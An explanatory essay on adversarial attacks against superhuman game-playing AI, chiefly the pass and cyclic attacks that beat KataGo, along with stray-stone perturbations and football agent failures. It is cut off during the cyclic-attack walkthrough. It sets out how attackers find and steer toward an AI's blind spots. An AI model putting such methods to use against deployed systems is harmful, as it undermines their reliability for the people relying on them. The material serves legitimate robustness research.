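# Why game-playing AI systems that ignore the wider world are easily deceived

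## What a game-playing program knows and what it leaves out

The computer program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This opponent won most of its games against KataGo, but ordinary amateurs defeat it. It won by drawing KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well.

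One explanation of the result is that KataGo is a narrow system, meaning an AI system trained for one task, with no information or goals beyond it. On this account, an opponent can deceive the program because it lacks the context to detect a change in its situation. Here, to deceive a system means to lead it into a false evaluation through legal or ordinary inputs, whether or not it has beliefs.

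### The game of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once they are on the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent.

An empty point next to a stone, along a line of the grid, is a liberty of that stone. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and the usual way to make a group live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone in either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot be made safe is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the players race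 to fill liberties, and a single miscounted liberty can decide the game. Another rule, ko, stops players from capturing back and forth forever by forbidding moves that repeat an earlier position.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, typically 7.5. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they play on or call a referee.

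Programs cannot confer in this way, so they need an automatic scoring rule. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule that KataGo met most often in training. It removes only stones that an algorithm can prove dead, then counts an empty region for a colour only if the region touches no stones of the other colour. A few stray stones that any human would consider dead can therefore deprive the opponent of a large territory.

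Players of unequal strength can even out a game with handicap stones, usually at most nine, which the weaker player, as Black, puts on the board before White's first move. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine handicap stones would win practically every game against a person or a machine.

### How the program chooses and learns its moves

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. KataGo's developer, Wu (2019), showed in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* how to reach the same level with far less computing. The design is still in use. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its closest practical precedent.

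The program has a neural network with two outputs. One, the policy network, gives every possible move a probability to pick out likely good ones. The other, the value network, estimates who is winning. In practice, the two share most of their layers. Gleave and colleagues compare the policy network to a player's intuition, and the next component, tree search, to a player imagining how a line of play would unfold.

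Tree search looks ahead through possible continuations. Each step starts at the current position and follows moves that the policy network favours, that have led to good evaluations so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. When the search reaches a new position, it adds it to the tree and includes the value network's estimate in the average for every move on the path. Each such step is called a visit, and more visits per move mean stronger play. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. The search uses the same network for the opponent's turns, so the program in effect treats its opponent as a copy of itself.

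That assumption fits the way the program learns, which is self-play: training in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays both sides, making 800 visits per move. At the end the rules determine a result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity

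l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the value network's estimate *v* and the actual result. The second pulls the policy network's probabilities *p* towards *π*, the distribution of moves the search produced. The third only keeps the parameters small. Better networks improve the search, which then supplies better targets for the networks. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go in this loop. Wu also trained KataGo to predict other targets, including the final score, the final owner of each point and the opponent's next move, but these are also facts about the game.

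*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one can be both general and strong. It is the method that is general, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The instance that plays Go contains no knowledge of chess.

What the network can respond to depends on what goes into it, and both papers list the inputs in full.

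| Information | AlphaZero, playing Go | KataGo, in Wu's 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | Both players' stones | Both players' stones, with a mark on those that have one, two or three liberties |
| Recent play | The current position and the seven before it | The last five moves, including passes |
| Rules | The colour to play; the search applies the rules themselves | Komi, the ko rule in force, moves that ko forbids, whether a player may capture his own stones |
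| Computed hints | None | Stones open to a common capturing sequence; areas that are provably safe |
| Who the opponent is, how strong, and why they are playing | None | None |
| Earlier games, or anything unusual about the match | None | None |

A person at a Go club knows much of what the last two rows leave out. She knows her opponent's rank, so she looks for a trap when a strong player makes a strange move but ignores the same move from a beginner. If she lost to a trick last week, she remembers it.

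The table needs two qualifications. First, moves carry some evidence about the player, so a network could in principle infer from the last few that it faces an odd opponent. In self-play, however, the opponent is always a near copy of the network, so this inference would rarely have improved a prediction. Second, KataGo's training was broader than that of most programs of its type, so its defeats cannot be due to training only on standard games. Wu varied the board from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, randomised komi and several rules, played 5% of games with a handicap and started another 5% from highly unusual openings.

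### The argument in premises

The claim that narrowness makes a system easy to deceive can be put in four steps.

1. Training rewards a narrow system only for success within its task.
2. The system does not learn what earns no reward there.
3. It therefore has no independent check when its situation departs from the situations it trained on.
4. An opponent who can choose the situation can therefore make the system fail.

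The first premise is true by construction for programs like AlphaZero, because their training formula uses only the result of the game and the output of the search.

The second premise is too strong. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions and KataGo's main training run in 2019 recorded 241 million, so almost every position in the middle of a new game is absent from the training data. KataGo usually plays such positions superbly. AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, also arrived at each of the twelve most popular human chess openings. Networks therefore acquire abilities that go beyond the examples they were rewarded for. A weaker premise is enough for the argument. When an ability earns no reward, training does nothing to produce it or keep it accurate, so it can appear only as a by-product.

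Tree search complicates the third step because it provides a real check on the networks' errors, though not an independent one. Search applies the exact rules and gives a true score to any line of play that reaches the end of the game, so looking far enough ahead should reveal a false evaluation. But search relies on the policy network to choose where to look and on the value network to estimate the outcome wherever it stops before the end, which in Go is nearly everywhere. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel out. That works when the errors point in different directions, but if the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, averaging over that class preserves the mistake.

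The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that weak spots exist and that an opponent can find them and steer the game there by legal moves. Wang and colleagues took it for granted that weak spots exist, since no computer can play a game as complex as Go perfectly. But they pointed out that these may be hard to find, because self-play tends to discover the easy exploits and train the program out of them. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, had made a similar case in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), saying that in self-play, whatever small thing one side discovers, the other immediately turns against it. On that view, a program that has played millions of games against an equal should have few weak spots left. Reasoning from the premises cannot show whether it does, so the question had to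 wait for experiments.

### What researchers said between 2016 and 2018

The computer scientist Michael Littman of Brown University was already pointing out that mastery of a game is a narrow achievement when AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In an interview during the match, quoted in Brown CS's *Michael Littman Comments On Google’s AlphaGo Program In TechCrunch* (2016), he said that "people are not optimized to one task". A week later, in the Scientific American article *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, Littman (2016) argued that when two otherwise equal devices compete at a task, the more streamlined one wins, because abilities that do not bear on the task are overhead. For example, a handaxe digs up roots better than a hand, and a hoe does it better than a handaxe, but at each step the tool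 loses some other use. He expected specialised machines to overtake people at any task with a clear and precise goal. He thought people would still have an intelligence that keeps redefining itself, so that the rules of the game and the measures of success keep changing.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described a different limit in 2017, two weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned Go from self-play alone. In ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game*, he called the program "still an example of narrow AI" because it depends on unlimited self-play with a perfect simulator, which few real tasks allow. People have to learn from far fewer examples, which they do by drawing on a lifetime of background knowledge. He also wanted AI systems to have mental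 models of the humans they deal with, though he was thinking of collaborators rather than adversaries.

According to a 2018 Quanta Magazine article, games like chess and Go hide nothing from the players and have an unambiguous goal. In the same article, Chelsea Finn, then working on robot learning at Berkeley, said that all the celebrated results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily, because "games are a very, very unusual thing". François Chollet of Google warned against overestimating the significance of game play, but also observed that simple, specialised tools can achieve a lot.

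None of these researchers predicted that a champion program would lose at its own game. They saw the limits of AlphaGo and its successors in other tasks, those with hidden information, vague goals or no simulator, and Littman's argument even suggests that narrowness is a strength within the game. Hsu (2020), a historian at the Computer History Museum, came somewhat closer in *AI and Play, Part 2*, describing most deep learning systems as fragile as well as special-purpose and attributing both traits to their need for large amounts of training data. KataGo lost on an ordinary board under the rules it was trained on, so the early statements alone cannot explain its defeats.

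### Three kinds of missing context

"Context" covers several different things that a program may lack, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

A program may lack experience of rare positions in its own game. It misjudges them even though the rules are the usual ones and every relevant fact is on the board, because such positions hardly ever came up in training. KataGo's best-known weakness is an example. It involves groups of stones that close into a ring, which Gleave and colleagues note are uncommon in human games too. Knowledge of the wider world would not obviously help, because a player who suspects a trick still has to read the position correctly.

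The game itself may also change, with a different board or scoring rule or an unfamiliar start. Wu remarked that almost all the major programs built on AlphaZero's design came with a fixed board size and fixed rules. Handicap games are a mild example. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on KataGo from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, says that programs such as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, play them badly. A program that maximises only its chance of winning has little to guide it when it starts so far behind that every move looks lost. KataGo does better because it also gives some weight to the score.

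The program also has no information about who the opponent is, what they want, whether the match is friendly or a deliberate probe for weaknesses, or how the last game went. More practice at Go cannot supply these facts, because the network has no input for them. Their absence matters most over a series of games. Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim (the system an attack is trained to beat) has a network that no longer changes, which is common once training has ended. Such a program can lose to the same trick a hundred times and be just as vulnerable to it in the next game.

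The remedies also differ. More training games can cover rare positions, and training under varied rules can prepare a program for altered games. To take account of facts outside the game, a program would need new inputs and training in which those inputs affect the result.

### Unfamiliar situations and hostile ones

A system's training distribution is the set of situations it encountered in training, weighted by how often it encountered them. A situation is out-of-distribution if it is rare in that set or absent from it. Nearly every Go position is new in its exact arrangement, so whether a position is out-of-distribution depends on how often the network trained on positions of the same kind. The term describes only how a position relates to past training. An out-of-distribution position can arise by accident, and the program may handle it perfectly well.

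A failure is adversarial if an opponent searched for it and brought it about, even if the input looks ordinary. For example, someone can add imperceptible static to a photograph and cause an image classifier to mislabel it. In Go, the attacker cannot edit the victim's inputs directly and can only play moves, so the attack is an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to beat one victim with legal moves rather than to play well in general.

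Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that arises in one self-play game out of 100,000. In the 4.2 million games of KataGo's main 2019 run, that position would turn up about 42 times, which may be too seldom for training to correct the error. Wu tested KataGo against ELF OpenGo in matches of 400 games, and if the position were equally rare there, each match would have about a 0.4% chance of containing it. The program would look sound by every ordinary measure of strength, but an opponent who knows how to bring the position about can produce it in every game.

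## How self-play leaves positions unlearned

A self-play program trains on a position only if both copies of the program choose moves that lead to it. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random, with probabilities that depend on how often its search visited each option, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

Self-play rarely produces plans that need several unlikely moves, because the probabilities of those moves multiply. Suppose a plan takes three moves, and the program would play each of them 1% of the time. It would then complete the plan in only one of every million opportunities, even if the other copy of the program did nothing to interrupt it.

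Developers add randomness to widen the range of games. They can draw moves according to their probabilities instead of always playing the most probable one, or add noise to the policy network's output. Both methods add variety close to the program's usual play, but an occasional random move does little to help the program find a plan that works only after ten consistent moves.

### Average results and the worst case

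A win rate is an average over the opponents that a program happened to meet. Exploitability measures how much a player loses, compared with perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. In a game where one side's gain is the other side's loss, the formula is

exploitability(π) = v* − min_σ u(π, σ)

Here *π* is the player's strategy, *σ* ranges over all opposing strategies, *u(π, σ)* is the player's average payoff, and *v\** is the payoff that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, *v\** is 0 because both players have the same options.

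A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each will lose on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. No opponent can do better, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. However, the player breaks even on average against a copy of itself or someone who mixes the three options equally, so no number of those games would reveal the weakness.

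In Go the gap can be much wider. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, *v\** is again 0. A program that always answers the same moves in the same way, and has one losing line with each colour, then has the maximum exploitability of 1, even if it beats every opponent who does not know those lines.

Finding an agent's worst opponent exactly requires considering every possible strategy, which is infeasible in a large game. Computer poker researchers had worked on approximations, but these depended on knowledge of poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022) replaced that knowledge with learning. Its method, ISMCTS-BR, holds one agent fixed and uses tree search and a neural network to train a best response, the strategy that scores highest against that agent. The paper applied the method to several two-player games and various agents,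 some built on AlphaZero. It also criticised earlier research for judging agents by the games they happened to play, which typically does not measure their worst-case performance.

A learned best response, meaning an opponent trained to beat a fixed agent, gives only a lower limit on that agent's exploitability. A win shows a real weakness, but a loss may mean either that the agent is sound or that the opponent did not train well enough to find the flaw. The attacks on KataGo also used an opponent trained against a fixed victim.

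### How tree search passes over a good move

Tree search ought to protect a program in positions that its networks misjudge. How well it does so depends on the rule for choosing which move to examine next. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, give the usual rule, PUCT, in this form:

score(a) = Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

For each move *a*, *Q(a)* is the average of the evaluations found so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P(a)* is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move. *N(a)* is the number of visits to that move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and *C* is a constant. The search takes the move with the highest score. The second term is an exploration bonus, which grows slowly while the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it visits this one. Because the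 bonus is proportional to the prior, the search may not visit a move for a very long time if the policy network gives it a very low probability.

In this example, an opponent has set a trap that one move refutes. The policy network gives the usual reply a prior of 0.9 and the refutation a prior of 0.001. The usual reply has a value of 0.10, the untried refutation starts at 0, and *C* is 1.5. If we ignore the other moves, the scores develop as follows.

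| Visits so far, all to the usual reply | Score of the usual reply | Score of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.234 | 0.015 |
| 1,600 | 0.134 | 0.060 |
| 6,200 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

The winning refutation overtakes the usual reply at about 6,100 visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, and Wu gives the same figure for ELF OpenGo. At that setting, the search would end without ever trying the refutation.

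A single visit to the refutation may not be enough, because it only adds the value network's estimate of the resulting position. If that estimate is wrongly −0.2, the move now looks bad and its exploration bonus has halved. By the same formula, the search doesn't visit the move again until it has made about 164,000 visits in total. Each visit normally adds one position to the tree, so reading a line five moves deep takes at least five visits. If the evaluations stay at −0.2, the fifth comes after about a million visits in total.

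Training can then make the omission permanent, because the policy network learns to reproduce each move's share of the search visits, and a move without visits has a target of zero. Adding noise counteracts this. In Kong and colleagues' self-play, a quarter of the prior at the start of each search was random. The refutation may therefore get a few visits in training, but the search will drop it again if the value network misjudges the positions that follow.

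*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this kind in positions with proven answers. A life-and-death problem is a Go puzzle in which one player tries to make a group of stones safe and the other tries to capture it. The researchers ran a solver, a program that searches until it has proved the result, on 106 problems from a well-known collection by the professional Cho Chikun. The better of two versions solved 83 within five minutes each. For seven of the solved problems, the researchers compared the network's initial output with the proof.

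The worst misjudgements involved a rare pattern, *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back in the space those stones leave. In one problem the network rated a position at 0.99 for White, although Black wins it. In a similar problem the policy network ranked the correct first move second, with a probability of 0.11. But the value network rated the position after that move at 0.99 for the other side, and only a long search lowered this to −0.95.

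Shih and colleagues suggested that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. They studied a small network trained on life-and-death problems, so their numbers do not carry over to KataGo. But their results show that a value network can be almost certain of the wrong winner even when the prior is reasonable.

Some of these failures occur in common positions, so rarity cannot explain them all. Shih and colleagues recall that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which are common and which beginners learn to read. In a ladder, one player repeatedly leaves a group with a single liberty. The other extends the group, and the chase zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge or a stone that lets the group escape. That stone may be far from where the ladder starts. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues traced the difficulty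 to the local nature of convolutional networks, which build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. A search can follow the chase instead, but it has to go dozens of moves deep.

### Adding stones that make no difference

In an experiment published in 2022, Lan and colleagues tested whether a superhuman program would still play sensibly after they added one or two pointless stones to the board. The altered positions were legal but unlikely to arise in self-play, because strong players do not waste moves like this.

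To check that an added stone was pointless and that the program's response was wrong, Lan and colleagues used a large KataGo network with 800 simulations as a reference. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in territory that one player already held and changed the reference network's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with a pass. An attack on the value network succeeded if the program evaluated the original position correctly but was off by at least 50 percentage points after the stone was added. An attack on the choice of move succeeded if the program switched from a good move to one that lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

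In one example, KataGo, playing Black, could kill a large white group with a single move. After the researchers added two stray stones elsewhere, KataGo, using 50 simulations, saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

The attack with up to two stones found at least one failure in the following shares of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games with a false evaluation | Games with a losing move |
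|---|---|---|
| 1 (networks alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

With a single stone and 50 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in 21% of the games. Such failures were not easy to find. At 50 simulations, the attack had to query KataGo about 90,000 times per game on average.

Lan and colleagues then checked 100 randomly chosen examples with three amateur players. The amateurs soon agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They recognised every mistake the networks made without search, but could confirm only 70% of the mistakes the program made with search, since search removes the crudest blunders and leaves subtler ones.

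The programs were fooled partly because the network receives a list of recent moves and relied too heavily on the last one, which in a normal game is a good clue to which part of the board matters. When the researchers averaged KataGo's policy over two different orders of the same moves, the one-stone attack on its choice of move succeeded 58% of the time, down from 84%, and the two-stone attack 89% of the time, down from 100%. In self-play the last move nearly always has a purpose, so training does little to teach the network that it might be a distraction.

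In their experiment, Lan and colleagues used at most 50 simulations, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero's 1,600, and placed the stones directly on the board. They showed that weak spots exist close to ordinary games, but not that an opponent could reach them. They had no systematic way to lead a program into such positions by playing against it, and they named this as an open problem.

### Searching a football field for failures

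Simulated football provides another example of a system that is strong on average but weak in some positions. TiZero, which controls a team in the eleven-a-side video game Google Research Football, trained for 45 days through self-play and a graded series of exercises. It was the first system to learn the full game from scratch. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly.

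Their method, MADRID, compares two matches from the same arrangement of players and ball. In one, TiZero plays itself. In the other, a reference team takes over one side. The difference in result estimates TiZero's regret, or how much better another team would have done in its place:

regret ≈ V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

*V* is +1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens. MADRID divides the field into 160 cells by ball position and keeps the arrangement with the highest regret for each cell, so that it collects failures from all over the field instead of many versions of the same one. It shifts the players and the ball slightly in these arrangements and tests again. The reference teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game.

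TiZero was stronger than every reference team on random arrangements, but on the arrangements that MADRID found, a weaker team did better than TiZero about 90% of the time. Reference teams scored against TiZero in about 70% of these matches, which lasted 128 steps instead of the 3,000 of a full game.

Some of TiZero's failures were elementary. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and from certain positions its players shot at their own goal. It also struggled against slow opponents. Its players always sprint, and in defence they try to block an attacker instead of tackling. In one case, three of them failed to stop a player who ran slowly past them and scored. Because TiZero trained mainly against sprinting versions of itself, it would have had little chance to learn how to defend against slow players, though Samvelyan and colleagues did not test this cause separately.

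The percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. Chance affects the outcome of a shot, each estimate is an average of only four repetitions, and a search that keeps the highest values will also keep some lucky ones. But luck does not explain repeated passes to offside players. As in the Go experiment, the researchers set up the positions themselves, so the results don't show how often an opponent could create them from the kick-off.

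### Small games with known answers

In Go, Lan and colleagues had to use a stronger program as the judge, since nobody knows the perfect move. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem in a July 2026 study by training AlphaZero on two games that a computer can solve exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

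The researchers compared standard AlphaZero with a version whose training also rewarded the policy network for matching the solver's best moves. They measured how often each version played a best move, first in 60 full games of self-play and then in positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game | Standard, full games | Standard, random positions | With solver's help, full games | With solver's help, random positions |
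|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 100% | 82.9% |

Standard AlphaZero made at least one mistake in every one of these games, and in Connect Four it usually went wrong within its first two moves. In all three settings it did worse in random positions than in its own games.

The larger Chomp board shows uneven coverage most clearly. With the solver's help, AlphaZero played all 60 games perfectly, yet it missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggested that a program that plays well enough to avoid certain positions gets no practice in them. On the smaller board the pattern was reversed, with some mistakes in full games and none in 34 random positions. The explanation is plausible, but these samples are too small to prove it.

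Self-play can produce wrong training targets as well as too few. In standard AlphaZero's Connect Four games, 814 positions were lost for the player to move, according to the solver. That player still won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the other copy failed to take advantage. When this happens in training, the value network's target for a lost position is a win. Both copies share the weakness that causes this error, so more games between them do not automatically correct it.

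The researchers also gave the network the three most recent positions in Chomp instead of only the current one. This did not help, and on the 9 × 10 board the share of best moves fell to 48.3%.

These training runs were small, with about 7,000 self-play games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 21 million for Go. Longer training might remove many of the mistakes. Kong and colleagues warned against extending their results to other games and said they had not isolated the cause.

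### The cost of searching enough

One objection is that a program with enough search must find the best move whatever its networks suggest. Lan and colleagues granted this in principle, since unlimited simulations would amount to checking every outcome. The PUCT formula supports it too, because the exploration bonus of any neglected move grows until the search tries it.

The experiments also show that search can correct a network's mistakes. The attack with meaningless stones became less successful as KataGo's simulations rose from 25 to 50, and the life-and-death solver reached the right result even when the network predicted the wrong winner with 99% confidence.

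The difficulty with search is the amount of computation it takes. A Go position offers roughly 250 moves, so looking at every line of four moves means examining almost four billion positions, and six moves mean more than 200 trillion. A practical search has to skip nearly all of them, and where the policy network guides it badly, the number it must examine can rise steeply. The simpler version of Shih and colleagues' solver examined 522,342 positions to solve the problem with the 0.99 misjudgement. Lan and colleagues mention tactical problems in which Go programs needed millions of simulations.

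Better methods can reduce the amount of search needed. The second version of the solver reuses results it has already proved when they apply to a new position, and it solved the same problem after 46,557 positions. But a solver has an easier task than a program playing a full game, because it is told which stones are at stake and can stop as soon as their fate is certain. If the networks of a program in a full game rate a trap as harmless, nothing indicates that the move needs half a million visits instead of 1,600, so the program would have to search that deeply on every move.

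The solver searches about 200,000 positions in five minutes on an older graphics card. Searching even that many for each move would take one side more than 12 hours in a 300-move game. Faster hardware would shorten the time, but to learn from searches this deep, the program would have to run them throughout millions of self-play games. An attacker facing a fixed network has an easier task because it can spend days looking for a single line that beats the network, while the program has to find the right reply in the time allowed for one move.

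## The attacks that beat the Go program KataGo

Lan and colleagues had placed stray stones on the board themselves, which no opponent in a real game can do. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent, the adversary, to beat KataGo in whole games. Their pass attack gets KataGo to end the game too early, but works only when the program searches very little. Their cyclic attack captures a large group of KataGo's stones and still wins most games when KataGo searches with 10 million visits per move.

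### What the attacker can see and do

The adversary had grey-box access, meaning it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output but could not inspect the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

A high win rate alone would not show that the adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo, because a stronger Go program would also beat it, as would KataGo itself with more time to search. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the attack used. They also looked for a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and ordinary human players beat the adversary. General strength cannot explain such a circle, so the adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness. There was some reason to expect no circles at this level, because Czarnecki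 and colleagues had argued in 2020 that in real games like Go, the stronger player wins more reliably as both players get better.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary trains by playing against a fixed version of KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's tree search differs from KataGo's in how it handles the opponent's moves. On the adversary's own turns, the search balances moves with good evaluations against untried ones, as usual. When a simulated line reaches the victim's turn, the search runs KataGo's policy network on the position and randomly samples a reply from the resulting probabilities. It can therefore find moves that work against KataGo's likely replies, even if a better player would refute them.

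For example, suppose a move wins if KataGo replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly. An ordinary search that finds the refutation rates the move close to −1, a certain loss. If KataGo's policy network assigns the wrong reply a probability of 95%, the adversary's search rates the same move at about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

This prediction is accurate only for a victim that plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of the victim's simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could require almost 2.5 million visits. They used the search-free model of the victim for training and for most of their tests.

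The adversary starts with random parameters and at first loses almost every game. It can still learn from these losses because, like KataGo, it also trains to predict things such as who will own each point. It faces a curriculum of progressively stronger victims, beginning with an early KataGo network, which was available because KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training. For the cyclic attack, the researchers used eleven successive networks without search, then gave the strongest of them increasing amounts of search, from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary moved to the next stage once it won more than half of its games, or 75% in the stages with search.

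The adversary's network is small and needs about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position as the largest KataGo network in the series. The table gives training compute in days on one V100 graphics processor.

| System | V100 days | Share of KataGo's training | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million |
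| KataGo's strongest network at the time | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

The cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many games in training as KataGo. Its computing was a larger percentage of KataGo's because the victim searched deeply in every game late in the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits.

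### The pass attack

In the pass attack, the adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo dominates. Human players would award KataGo a huge win, but under the automatic scoring rule the scattered stones deprive it of the territory around them. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead because of its corner.

Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against this version. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. But KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network estimated its chance of winning these games at 98.6%,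 and it won 98.8% of them, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions.

Much simpler opponents also had some success. One played random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible and won 45% of its games when KataGo was Black and did not search. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to an opponent that chose its moves entirely at random. None of these simple attacks worked well once KataGo searched with four visits per move.

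The trained attack also fails against a modest amount of search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo made 8 visits per move. When the attack simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate rose to 88% at 8 visits but was only 8% at 16, and at 32 the attack no longer worked.

### The dispute over the scoring rule

The first version of the paper contained only the pass attack, and Go players objected. Several commenters in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo had won these games under any rules that people use. They said the adversary had exploited a technicality of computer scoring that KataGo had not trained for, and that a program meant as a partner for human players was right to pass.

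One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules. Its network receives the rules in force as an input. These rules excuse a player from capturing dead stones in some areas, but only where the surrounding groups are so secure that the opponent could not capture them with any number of moves in a row. KataGo's groups in the disputed games were not that secure. KataGo also has settings that make it pass in a more human way, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off.

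KataGo also stopped passing when it was given more search, which counts against the objection. Looking further ahead would not have changed its decision if it had simply been playing by different rules. One critic withdrew his claim for this reason and concluded that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

Another commenter made a narrower objection, which still stands. The policy network doesn't need to play well on its own, since even a little search corrects this mistake. Training it to recognise such odd positions might also take up capacity that would be more useful elsewhere. The pass attack therefore exposes a flaw in how the network chooses moves without search, but hardly one in the program as people normally run it, with search.

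None of this applies to the cyclic attack. Before training the second adversary, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was unconditionally its own. The patched program won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary, so the second adversary had to win another way. It captures stones, which counts under every version of the rules.

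The patch had a drawback in standoffs known as seki, where whichever player moves first loses stones. A program that isn't allowed to pass has to make the losing move. To rule out that the cyclic adversary depended on such side effects, the researchers also tested it against the unpatched program. At 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program, slightly more than the 95.7% it won against the patched one.

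### The cyclic attack, move by move

This attack targets a cyclic group, a ring of KataGo's connected stones. The adversary has a small group of stones inside the ring and more stones surrounding it from outside. KataGo can save the ring by making two eyes, connecting it to a safe group or capturing some of the stones around it. Otherwise the adversary can capture the whole ring.

A strong Go player on the research team analysed a typical game in which the adversary was White and KataGo made 1,600 visits per move. The adversary began with poor moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

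At move 20, the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. The adversary played most of its other moves near the edge, which left the centre to KataGo, whose stones gradually formed a ring around the group.

From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo left many of these moves unanswered, possibly because it was already so strong in that area. Until move 189, it could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a wide margin. The analyst thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. After move 189, the ring could not escape, though play went on for another 109 moves.

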